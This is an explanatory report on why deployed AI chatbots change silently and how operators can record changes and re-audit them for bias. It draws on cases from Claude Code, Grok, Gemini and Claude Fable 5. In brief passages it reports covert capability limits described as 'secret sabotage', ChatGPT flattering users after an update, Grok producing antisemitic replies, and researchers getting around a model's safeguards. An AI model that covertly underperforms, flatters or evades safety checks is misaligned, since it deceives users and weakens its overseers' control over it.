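# Documenting model changes and continuously auditing deployed AI chatbots for bias

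## What a deployed chatbot is made of and who controls it

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Many companies and public bodies also put the same technology inside their own products, such as a help desk or a tool for sorting job applications.

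The companies that make chatbots keep changing them after release, but most people who test them for bias do so only once. This report examines a proposal that everyone who operates a chatbot should, at a minimum, record every change that can alter its behaviour, monitor it in use, and repeat bias audits for as long as it runs. A bias audit measures whether the system treats groups of people differently.

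Much of the argument depends on three facts: a chatbot has many parts, different organisations control them, and some can change without outsiders noticing.

### The model

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the company sets by training. In pre-training, the company runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the company adjusts the same weights further, using example conversations, ratings of answers and tasks with checkable results, until the model follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of the manner that users recognise in a chatbot, including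 how it handles touchy subjects, comes from post-training.

The weights are not divided by subject. Fine-tuning, a little extra training on one kind of material, typically changes all of them. It can also alter answers on unrelated subjects, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. So a company that retrains a model to write better code cannot assume that the model's answers about, say, immigrants have stayed the same.

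No one can reliably determine such answers from the weights either, so companies and researchers use evaluation, which means giving the model a set of questions and scoring its responses. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. For example, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests for social bias.

### One message, from question to answer

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether they can vote in their state's primary election. Before the question reaches a model, the application attaches the user's account details, and a router may use these to select the model variant that answers. Two users on different subscriptions, or in different arms of an experiment the company is running, may therefore get different models.

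Next, software assembles a longer text around the question. The text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message. The software then adds any facts the product has stored about the user from earlier chats (its memory), the user's custom instructions and the conversation so far. The model processes all of this together, so changing a few lines of the system prompt can affect every answer. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of the X platform. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

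An input filter, often a smaller model, then checks the message for harmful requests. It can block the message or change the instructions that reach the main model. If the message passes, the main model starts to write. It may call a tool such as a web search, in which case software runs the search and adds the results to the text. An answer about voting rules then depends on which pages the search found that day. An output filter may check the draft before the application displays it with formatting and links. The product layer is everything in this chain except the main model.

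OpenAI controls every part of ChatGPT except the few settings it leaves to users. In other products, control is split between a provider, which trains and serves the model, and a deployer, which uses the model in its own product or decisions. For example, a recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on Claude chooses the model, writes the system prompt, connects the tools and decides what to store about each applicant. Anthropic still controls the weights, the machines and its own filters.

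The boundary is not always clear. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safety classifiers in Claude Fable 5 can refuse a request, and the deployer may then have a different Claude model answer it. Because Anthropic controls the classifiers but the deployer decides whether to use a fallback, two products built on the same model can respond quite differently to the same question.

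### Why the same question can get different answers

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token *i* that could come next it computes a score, the logit $z_i$. Software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which *T* is the temperature:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If there are only two candidates, with logits of 2 and 1, the one with the higher logit has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1. Its chance rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%.

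A log probability is the logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, here about −0.31 for the favourite and −1.31 for its rival. A tester can learn far more from it than from the chosen word. If the favourite's chance slipped from 73% to 70%, someone who saw only the words would need many repetitions to notice, but the log probability would change immediately. Most services do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (addresses where a particular company serves a particular model) on the gateway OpenRouter, and 164 of them, or 23%, gave log probabilities on request. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, returns none and does not let customers set the temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

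A chatbot set to a temperature of zero does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on.

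Horace He asked the open model Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses matched, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the running time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

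Two different answers to the same question therefore don't prove that anyone has changed the system. They don't prove bias either, even if the question used a man's name one time and a woman's the other. A tester has to ask many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears.

### Aliases and pinned versions

A deployer's software requests a model by its identifier, a short name in each request. Some identifiers are aliases, which the provider may point to newer models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest, for instance, leads to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI repointed it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A product that relied on chat-latest went through three changes of model in under four months without its deployer touching anything. (OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.)

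A pinned version is an identifier that is meant to always return the same model. It often contains a date, but not always. Among Anthropic's older models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a pinned version. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, Anthropic told customers that it usually moves such aliases within a week of a new release, and advised them to use the dated names in production. Anthropic has dropped the dates since the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the belief that such undated names are not pinned as a common misconception.

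Pinning fixes the weights, but Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that its router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change under a pinned identifier, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. These differences may not always be minor. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI corrected an image-handling fault that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

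### The application and the API

Members of the public use a model through an application such as the ChatGPT website, while developers and most researchers send requests to the same model from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). Testing through the API is much easier, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes study through the chat interface as difficult and costly. But a bare API request doesn't include memory, earlier conversation or the application's instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the Claude applications begin every conversation with such instructions, called a system prompt, and that updates to it do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the prompt used in some chats with web search switched off.

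Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems score differently through the API and in the application. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks by both routes within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. They switched off memory, and tools where they could. Scores through the API were still 3.4 percentage points higher on average. One test measures flattery by checking whether a model sides with the writer of a story and also with the writer of a version that reverses the blame. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% on this test through the API and 44.2% in the application.

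On the BBQ bias benchmark, scores through the API and in the application differed by only about two points on average, but that was enough to reverse a ranking. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) and lower in the application (90.8% to 93.9%). A buyer who wanted the less biased model would have chosen differently depending on whether the test used the API or the application.

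The researchers then tried to imitate the applications by adding publicly circulated system prompts. The average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4 (these figures ignore the direction of each gap, which is why they exceed 3.4). Changes to temperature and reasoning settings did not explain the gap either. The cause remains unknown because the circulated prompts may have been out of date, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the applications used the same weights. Whatever the cause, a score measured through the API may not hold for the applications.

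It is doubtful that the application is more restrained than the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports psychological questionnaires given to seven models through both, and the API versions showed less hostility.

This uncertainty lets both sides of a dispute defend their position. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. In one study she covered, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had tested partly through an API. The testers answered that they had found Claude's API and web responses comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and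 Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Readers cannot directly check which safeguards were running.

### Provider, deployer and auditor

An auditor is anyone who tests the system to judge it. Some auditors work under contract and get inside access. Many are academics, journalists or campaigners without that access who send the system controlled questions and study its answers. The table shows what each party can normally see when a deployer builds on a provider's API.

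| Part of the system | Provider | Deployer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training | Full view | The identifier only | The identifier at best |
| Provider's routing, filters and machines | Full view | Effects, such as a refusal notice | Effects only |
| Deployer's system prompt, memory and tools | What arrives with each request | Full view | Published or leaked fragments |
| What users ask and receive | As far as the contract allows | Full view | Only what users share |
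| What happens to people afterwards | Little | Often a good deal | Little |

The bottom row matters especially for bias, because a recruitment firm knows whom it invited to interview and the provider of its model usually does not. Deployers who run an open-weight model (one whose weights the maker has published) on their own machines are an exception to the table, since they can inspect and control nearly everything.

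Outside auditors see the least of the system and face other obstacles too. Providers' terms of service may forbid automated use of the application, as Wang and colleagues note, which pushes testers back towards the API. When answers shift, an auditor without access to the separate layers cannot tell whether the provider changed the model, the system prompt or a filter. Metaxa and Engler point out that if no one asked a chatbot a particular question last year, nobody can find out today how it would have answered then, even if researchers later gain access.

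## What counts as a change to a model

To record every change to its chatbot, a company first needs to decide what counts as a change. The company may change the weights by retraining the model or replacing it. It may change the configuration, which is everything around the weights, such as the system prompt, a filter, a default setting or the server software. The chatbot's behaviour may also change, meaning that the same questions get a different mix of answers.

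New weights often change a chatbot's behavior. When OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in April 2025, for instance, ChatGPT began to flatter its users. But new weights do not always change the result of a particular test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. One Mistral model gave founders from elite universities about €24,100 more than others. Its successor gave them about €19,700 more, and chance could easily produce the gap between those two figures. An auditor who looked only at this measure could not have told that Mistral had replaced the model, though the two models did differ across the nine effects that Facchini measured.

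Behaviour can also change when the company has altered nothing, for example because a web search turns up new pages.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini sorts changes by whether an identifier still refers to the same model. In version drift it does, but the provider has changed how it delivers the model, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider has replaced or removed the model behind the identifier. In terms of the three definitions, version drift changes the configuration but keeps the weights, while product drift usually puts new weights under the same name. Neither term refers to behaviour, so either kind of change may or may not affect the answers.

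Version drift can be accidental. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice that a faulty update to its serving software lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Anthropic rolled the update back, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

An outsider usually cannot tell which kind of drift has occurred. Facchini sent identical prompts to the pinned version gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again in September 2026, 5,400 times each time. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. OpenAI might have changed how it served the model or substituted a different model under the same name, so Facchini claims only that the responses returned under that identifier had changed.

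OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output, but it does not give their dates. Facchini found this to be typical of providers, which give dates when they replace or shut down a model but rarely when they change how they serve it.

### The Gemini redirect

In a clear case of product drift, Google announced in its API changelog on 8 October 2026 that it was automatically routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It had released the older model for general use only eight weeks earlier. The older model's identifier contained a version number, unlike an alias such as gemini-flash-latest, which customers expect to point to different models over time. The changelog contains no earlier warning. Google also redirected gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash that day, and had redirected a preview model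 in March.

A redirect is harder to notice than a shutdown. Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June 2026, and any product still requesting it would have stopped working. In October, Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a different model, so products making those requests kept working. Facchini points out that Google disclosed the redirect on its website but not in the model's responses, so a deployer who did not read the changelog had little chance of finding out.

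The new model may also have been more biased. In September, gemini-3.7-flash favoured founders from elite universities by 0.41 standard deviations of the amount invested, and in October gemini-3.8-flash favoured them by 0.61. The advantage for women rose from 0.25 to 0.47. However, Facchini ran each model only once, and some models' results change considerably without any documented change to the model. Claude Fable 5.1's figure for elite universities, for example, rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks. These results therefore don't establish whether the redirect affected bias, although the redirect itself is certain.

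### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with a Claude model. In March 2026, users began to complain that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
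| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic lowered the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

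The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history for use in later steps. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools.

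The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. It was meant to curb the wordiness of the new Opus 4.7.

These changes looked like one general decline because each affected different users at different times. The first two overlapped for almost two weeks, and then none of the three was in force from 10 to 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble separating the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. Outsiders could measure the symptoms without finding the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing first.

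Anthropic's internal tests missed the second and third problems. For the first, the tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company accepted the loss in return for speed. InfoQ is therefore too harsh in writing that the tests failed to catch any of the three.

Human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Such sessions are ordinary for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in his own *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in idle sessions than in new ones.

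Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks and saw no drop in scores. After the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

The weights stayed the same, and the API was unaffected. An auditor who tested Opus 4.6 through the API every day that spring would have found no change, while people who used the same model in Claude Code got worse results. Facchini's scheme misses this case because it is about what an identifier returns. Lowering a default setting resembles version drift, but Anthropic did it in the product layer, where the identifier does not reflect the change. To cover such cases, an operator has to apply the idea of version drift to the whole application.

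Users also objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling them. One claimed that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them. A public, dated copy of the prompt would have made that claim easy to check. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make such changes easier to review.

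### Grok's system prompts in 2025

The three Grok incidents of 2025 relate more directly to bias because they concern what a chatbot says about politics and race. They also show that changes to a system prompt can come about in different ways.

xAI let users see Grok's system prompt, so in February they were able to spot an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

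In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat reprinted a statement in which xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording of the change. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

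Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to other code, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had restored a set of outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI experimented with the instructions and found the lines responsible, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to "keep it engaging". Together they led Grok to echo the extremist views in users' posts.

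xAI removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt on GitHub. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the prompts that xAI had already published and could not find the line about political correctness. xAI updated that public record by hand, and Willison recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. As things stood, a reader who had checked GitHub on 8 July would have seen no sign of the instructions that were shaping Grok's replies.

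xAI attributed the July incident to the prompt and not to the underlying model. Outsiders cannot fully check that either. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes, xAI has published little about Grok's training data or how it aligns the model. The revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided that it had solid evidence for them.

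### The redeployment of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 had at least three configurations in its first month. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company gave up the secrecy the next day, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

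On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The model returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

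Facchini counts this update as version drift because Anthropic documents a new filter and unchanged weights. That is right for requests that pass the filter. But when the filter blocks a request, a different model answers instead of Fable 5, which is closer to product drift. The same update can therefore be version drift for one user and product drift for another, depending on what they ask.

Its effect on test scores was just as uneven and depended on the task. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the company Mercor reports results on its APEX benchmarks. The returned model solved 54.8% of the software engineering tasks on the first try, roughly 10 points lower than in June and about halfway between its June score and Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged. Some users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions, according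 to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### Where to set the threshold

Operators need a rule for which changes to record. Under European Union law, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a record meant to explain shifts in behaviour has to include much smaller changes.

Recording every edit is the simplest rule and requires no judgement, but it produces a very long list. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, and each version may contain many edits. Someone looking for the cause of a problem would have to read all of them. The rule also misses changes made by a supplier. A deployer that used gemini-3.7-flash made no edit on 8 October, so its record would be blank on the day its model was replaced. A list of edits also describes only what people meant to do. The entry for Claude Code on 26 March would have incorrectly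 described the software as now deleting old reasoning once after an idle hour.

Another option is to record only edits that move the scores on a fixed test set. This ties the record to behaviour and keeps it short. But it would have left out the length limit in Claude Code, one of the three changes the operator later needed to find, because weeks of testing had shown no drop. Similarly, a test set of professional-services tasks would have missed the Fable 5 classifier, though one of coding tasks would have caught it. A bias test would miss any change that affects only groups or topics outside its questions.

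Test scores also change for reasons unrelated to the model. The operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first figure came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen by only about two points, and one extra error accounted for much of that. Keeping the test set fixed prevents misleading comparisons between different sets of tasks, but only repeated runs can show whether a small drop is more than chance.

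A third possibility is to record any edit that could affect safety or fairness. This rule targets the changes that matter most for bias, and it would certainly have covered the Fable 5 classifier. But someone has to predict each edit's effect in advance, and the July version of Grok shows how difficult that can be. It was instructed to be engaging and match the tone of a conversation. A reviewer could reasonably have judged this a matter of style with no bearing on fairness, yet xAI found that the instruction helped to produce hate speech. A cautious reviewer might decide that any instruction could affect fairness, but then the rule would cover every edit and the operator would have the same long list as before.

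These rules work better in combination. Software can log every edit automatically at little cost, and nobody has to read the log until something goes wrong. The operator can write a full entry whenever someone alters a part known to shape answers: the weights, the routing between models, the system prompt, the filters, the default settings, the memory or the tools. This decision depends on which part changed, so nobody has to guess at the effect. A deployer should also write an entry when its provider announces a change, and when repeated tests show a shift that no known edit explains.

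The operator should log the system prompt as the model receives it, not just the file that employees edit. The July 2025 problem came from an update to other code, so a log of edits to the prompt file could have missed it. A daily comparison of the assembled prompt would have shown the old instructions reappearing. The Claude Code bug would have been harder to catch this way because the conversation history differs in every session.

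This rule would have required an entry for the length limit on 16 April, even though every test looked fine. The entry would have given the people investigating the complaints a date and a line of text to test first, though it would not have warned anyone of the 3% drop.

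## How a model change is documented

AI companies already publish model cards, datasheets, system cards and release notes about their models. Most of these documents describe a single version, so a reader has to compare the documents for two versions to learn what changed.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that companies publish a one- or two-page document with every trained model they release. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition systems had disproportionately high error rates for some groups, such as darker-skinned women, and buyers would not have learned this from the documents that came with such systems.

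A model card has nine parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it |
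| Training data | The same for the training data, or at least the mix of groups in it |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, other warnings |

The quantitative analyses matter most for bias. Mitchell and colleagues ask for results on single groups, such as women, and on combinations, such as older women. To show why combinations are needed, they cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men who worked in the factories. Separate results for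 women and for Black people would also have missed the discrimination.

One of the paper's sample cards covers software that detects smiles in photographs. When the software labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more smiles on men's faces than on women's. Neither problem would have been visible in a single accuracy figure.

A chatbot has many uses, unlike a smile detector, which does one job and has a right answer for each photograph. The chatbot's developer therefore has to choose which tasks and groups to report on, and the model card will not show a bias that nobody thought to test for. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

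The original proposal covers changes briefly. The model details should state how the version differs from earlier ones, partly so that readers can match known faults to the right version. The second sample card shows how useful this can be by comparing results for versions 1 and 5 of TOXICITY, a model that estimates how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. The testers made the test sentences by inserting different identity terms into templates. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". Its developers then worked on the problem, and version 5 treated the groups more equally.

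Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a model card needs an update with every release. Their own example falls a little short, because a customer moving from version 4 to version 5 could not learn from it what had changed between the two.

### Datasheets and system cards

A datasheet describes a dataset the way a model card describes a model. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing how it performs under different conditions. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) recommends a similar document called a data card, which covers what the dataset contains, why and how its makers collected it, and its intended use. Such a document can reveal a source of bias, such as a group that barely appears in the data.

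A datasheet can also explain part of a change if the company retrained the model on new data. It doesn't help when the company edits a system prompt or a filter, since the data stay the same. Companies also disclose little about their training data, and a provider's customers will rarely have a datasheet.

A system card is a provider's longer report on the testing and safeguards of a released model or product, though companies use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. The project Free Systems has turned 28 such reports from nine companies into a set of trading cards called *Model Cards*, with dates from April 2025 to September 2026. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is labeled "28k words", apparently the length of the original document, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had imagined model cards of a page or two.

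The extra length leaves room for far more detail about tests, but companies write these reports for launches. OpenAI, for example, has said that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". All 28 entries in the Free Systems set belong to a named model. The set includes OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but not the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users that month. It has one entry for Claude Fable 5, dated June 2026, although the model came back in July with a new safety classifier. Free Systems may have left some documents out, but the pattern suggests that system cards are least likely to cover updates that keep the model's name, which are the hardest to notice.

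### Release notes

Release notes are short, dated announcements of what is new in a product. They come closest to a change record because they describe the difference between versions, but often in very general terms. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites Microsoft's note on a February 2022 update to its image recognition service, which mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements". A post by OpenAI on the difference between two versions of GPT-3 gave only two examples of the models' answers.

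More recent notices vary in the detail they give deployers. Google's changelog entry on the Gemini redirect listed the date, the old model and its replacement, so readers at least knew which model to test next. Anthropic's announcement of the return of Fable 5 was more informative because it included both the new classifier's success rate and its drawback, more false alarms on coding requests. Customers therefore knew in advance one way the product would get worse, and a programmer whose request was refused in July had an explanation.

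### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of what AI companies publish is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company disclosed. The average was 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

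The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

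Companies scored lowest on information about how they made their models, including the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points available in this area, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, also scored zero on basic model information such as size and architecture, so a deployer who moves from one of their models to the next may not know whether the new one is bigger.

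Two of the 100 items directly concern model changes, the change log and the versioning protocol (a published rule for naming versions). The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), defined both. A change log had to describe each change clearly enough for a technical reader, and each change was supposed to come with a new version number. A versioning protocol had to guarantee that the model under a fixed version number would not change, unless the company marked the version as "latest" or unstable.

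A company could meet both definitions without publishing any test results or stating which answers were likely to differ. The definitions also cover only the model, not the product around it. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt did not change the model or its version number, so a log of this kind could have omitted it. The 2025 index has a separate item for system prompts, but a company earns the point by disclosing the default prompt of only one product. A company can therefore score well on these items and still leave many changes unrecorded.

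### Negative flips

Even when a company publishes test scores for both versions, the scores can hide most of what happened. Suppose that it tests a chatbot on 100 questions. The old version answers 80 correctly and the new version 84. It would be natural to assume that the update fixed four answers and left the others alone. But it may have fixed ten and broken six:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
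|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 74 | 6 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The six questions that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong are negative flips. The change in the overall score reflects only the difference between fixes and negative flips, so a rise from 80 to 84 could include anywhere from 0 to 16 negative flips.

This matters for bias because the negative flips may mostly affect one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are about older people, and the old version was 80% accurate on both those 20 and the other 80. If all six negative flips concern older people and all ten fixes concern everyone else, accuracy falls to 50% on the questions about older people and rises to 92.5% on the rest. A release note could still truthfully report that overall accuracy improved by four points.

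Whether a changed answer counts as a failure can depend on the user. *Zeno* (2023), a paper on a tool for testing models, includes interviews with 18 practitioners. One practitioner's team needed Google's speech-to-text service to transcribe filler words such as "um". After an update the service stopped detecting them, and the team switched to Amazon. Many other customers would probably have preferred transcripts without filler words. Google could not have found this negative flip with a test set that treated filler words as errors, so deployers need to keep test questions drawn from their own use.

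A chatbot's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model, which makes real negative flips harder to identify. If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, two runs of the same version will give a right answer followed by a wrong one 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), which looks like a negative flip. A tester who asks 100 such questions once per version would expect about nine of these false flips. Repeating each question separates them from flips caused by a model change.

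### Model ChangeLists

Eyuboglu and colleagues developed a way to describe these differences in detail. They begin with two numbers. Each test question counts as +1 if the update fixed the answer, −1 if it broke the answer and 0 if nothing changed. The performance shift, μ, is the average of these values, and the inconsistency, σ, is their standard deviation. For *n* questions:

$$\mu=\frac{\text{fixed}-\text{broken}}{n},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\text{fixed}+\text{broken}}{n}-\mu^2$$

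In the example above, μ is 0.04 and σ is about 0.40. If the update had fixed four answers and broken none, μ would still be 0.04, but σ would be only about 0.20. Customers can tell from a high σ that the new version behaves differently on many questions, even if the average has barely moved.

The researchers applied these measures to updates of six commercial services, three that label the contents of images and three language models. Between March and November 2022, GPT-3's average score on 4,470 questions rose modestly, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score improved on 21.2% of the questions but fell on 14%, or about 600 questions. Some of those falls were not strictly negative flips, because the scoring gave partial credit and some answers got only somewhat worse.

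The next task is to find out what the worse answers have in common. A ChangeList is a report on the kinds of example, called slices, where performance has gone up or down. Producing one takes three steps:

1. Software groups similar test examples together and looks for groups on which the two versions perform differently.
2. A person decides what the examples in each group have in common and checks this by labelling a small sample. Without the check, a group that seems to contain historic photographs might turn out to contain modern ones in black and white.
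3. The results go into a searchable web page, where customers can look up the slices that matter for their own product.

The researchers found more than 100 slices with a significant change across the six updates, and the new version was worse on 63 of them. Google's image service, for example, improved slightly overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at recognising people in black and white images fell by 17.7 percentage points. That drop would have mattered much more than the overall improvement to a newspaper that used the service to search its photo archive.

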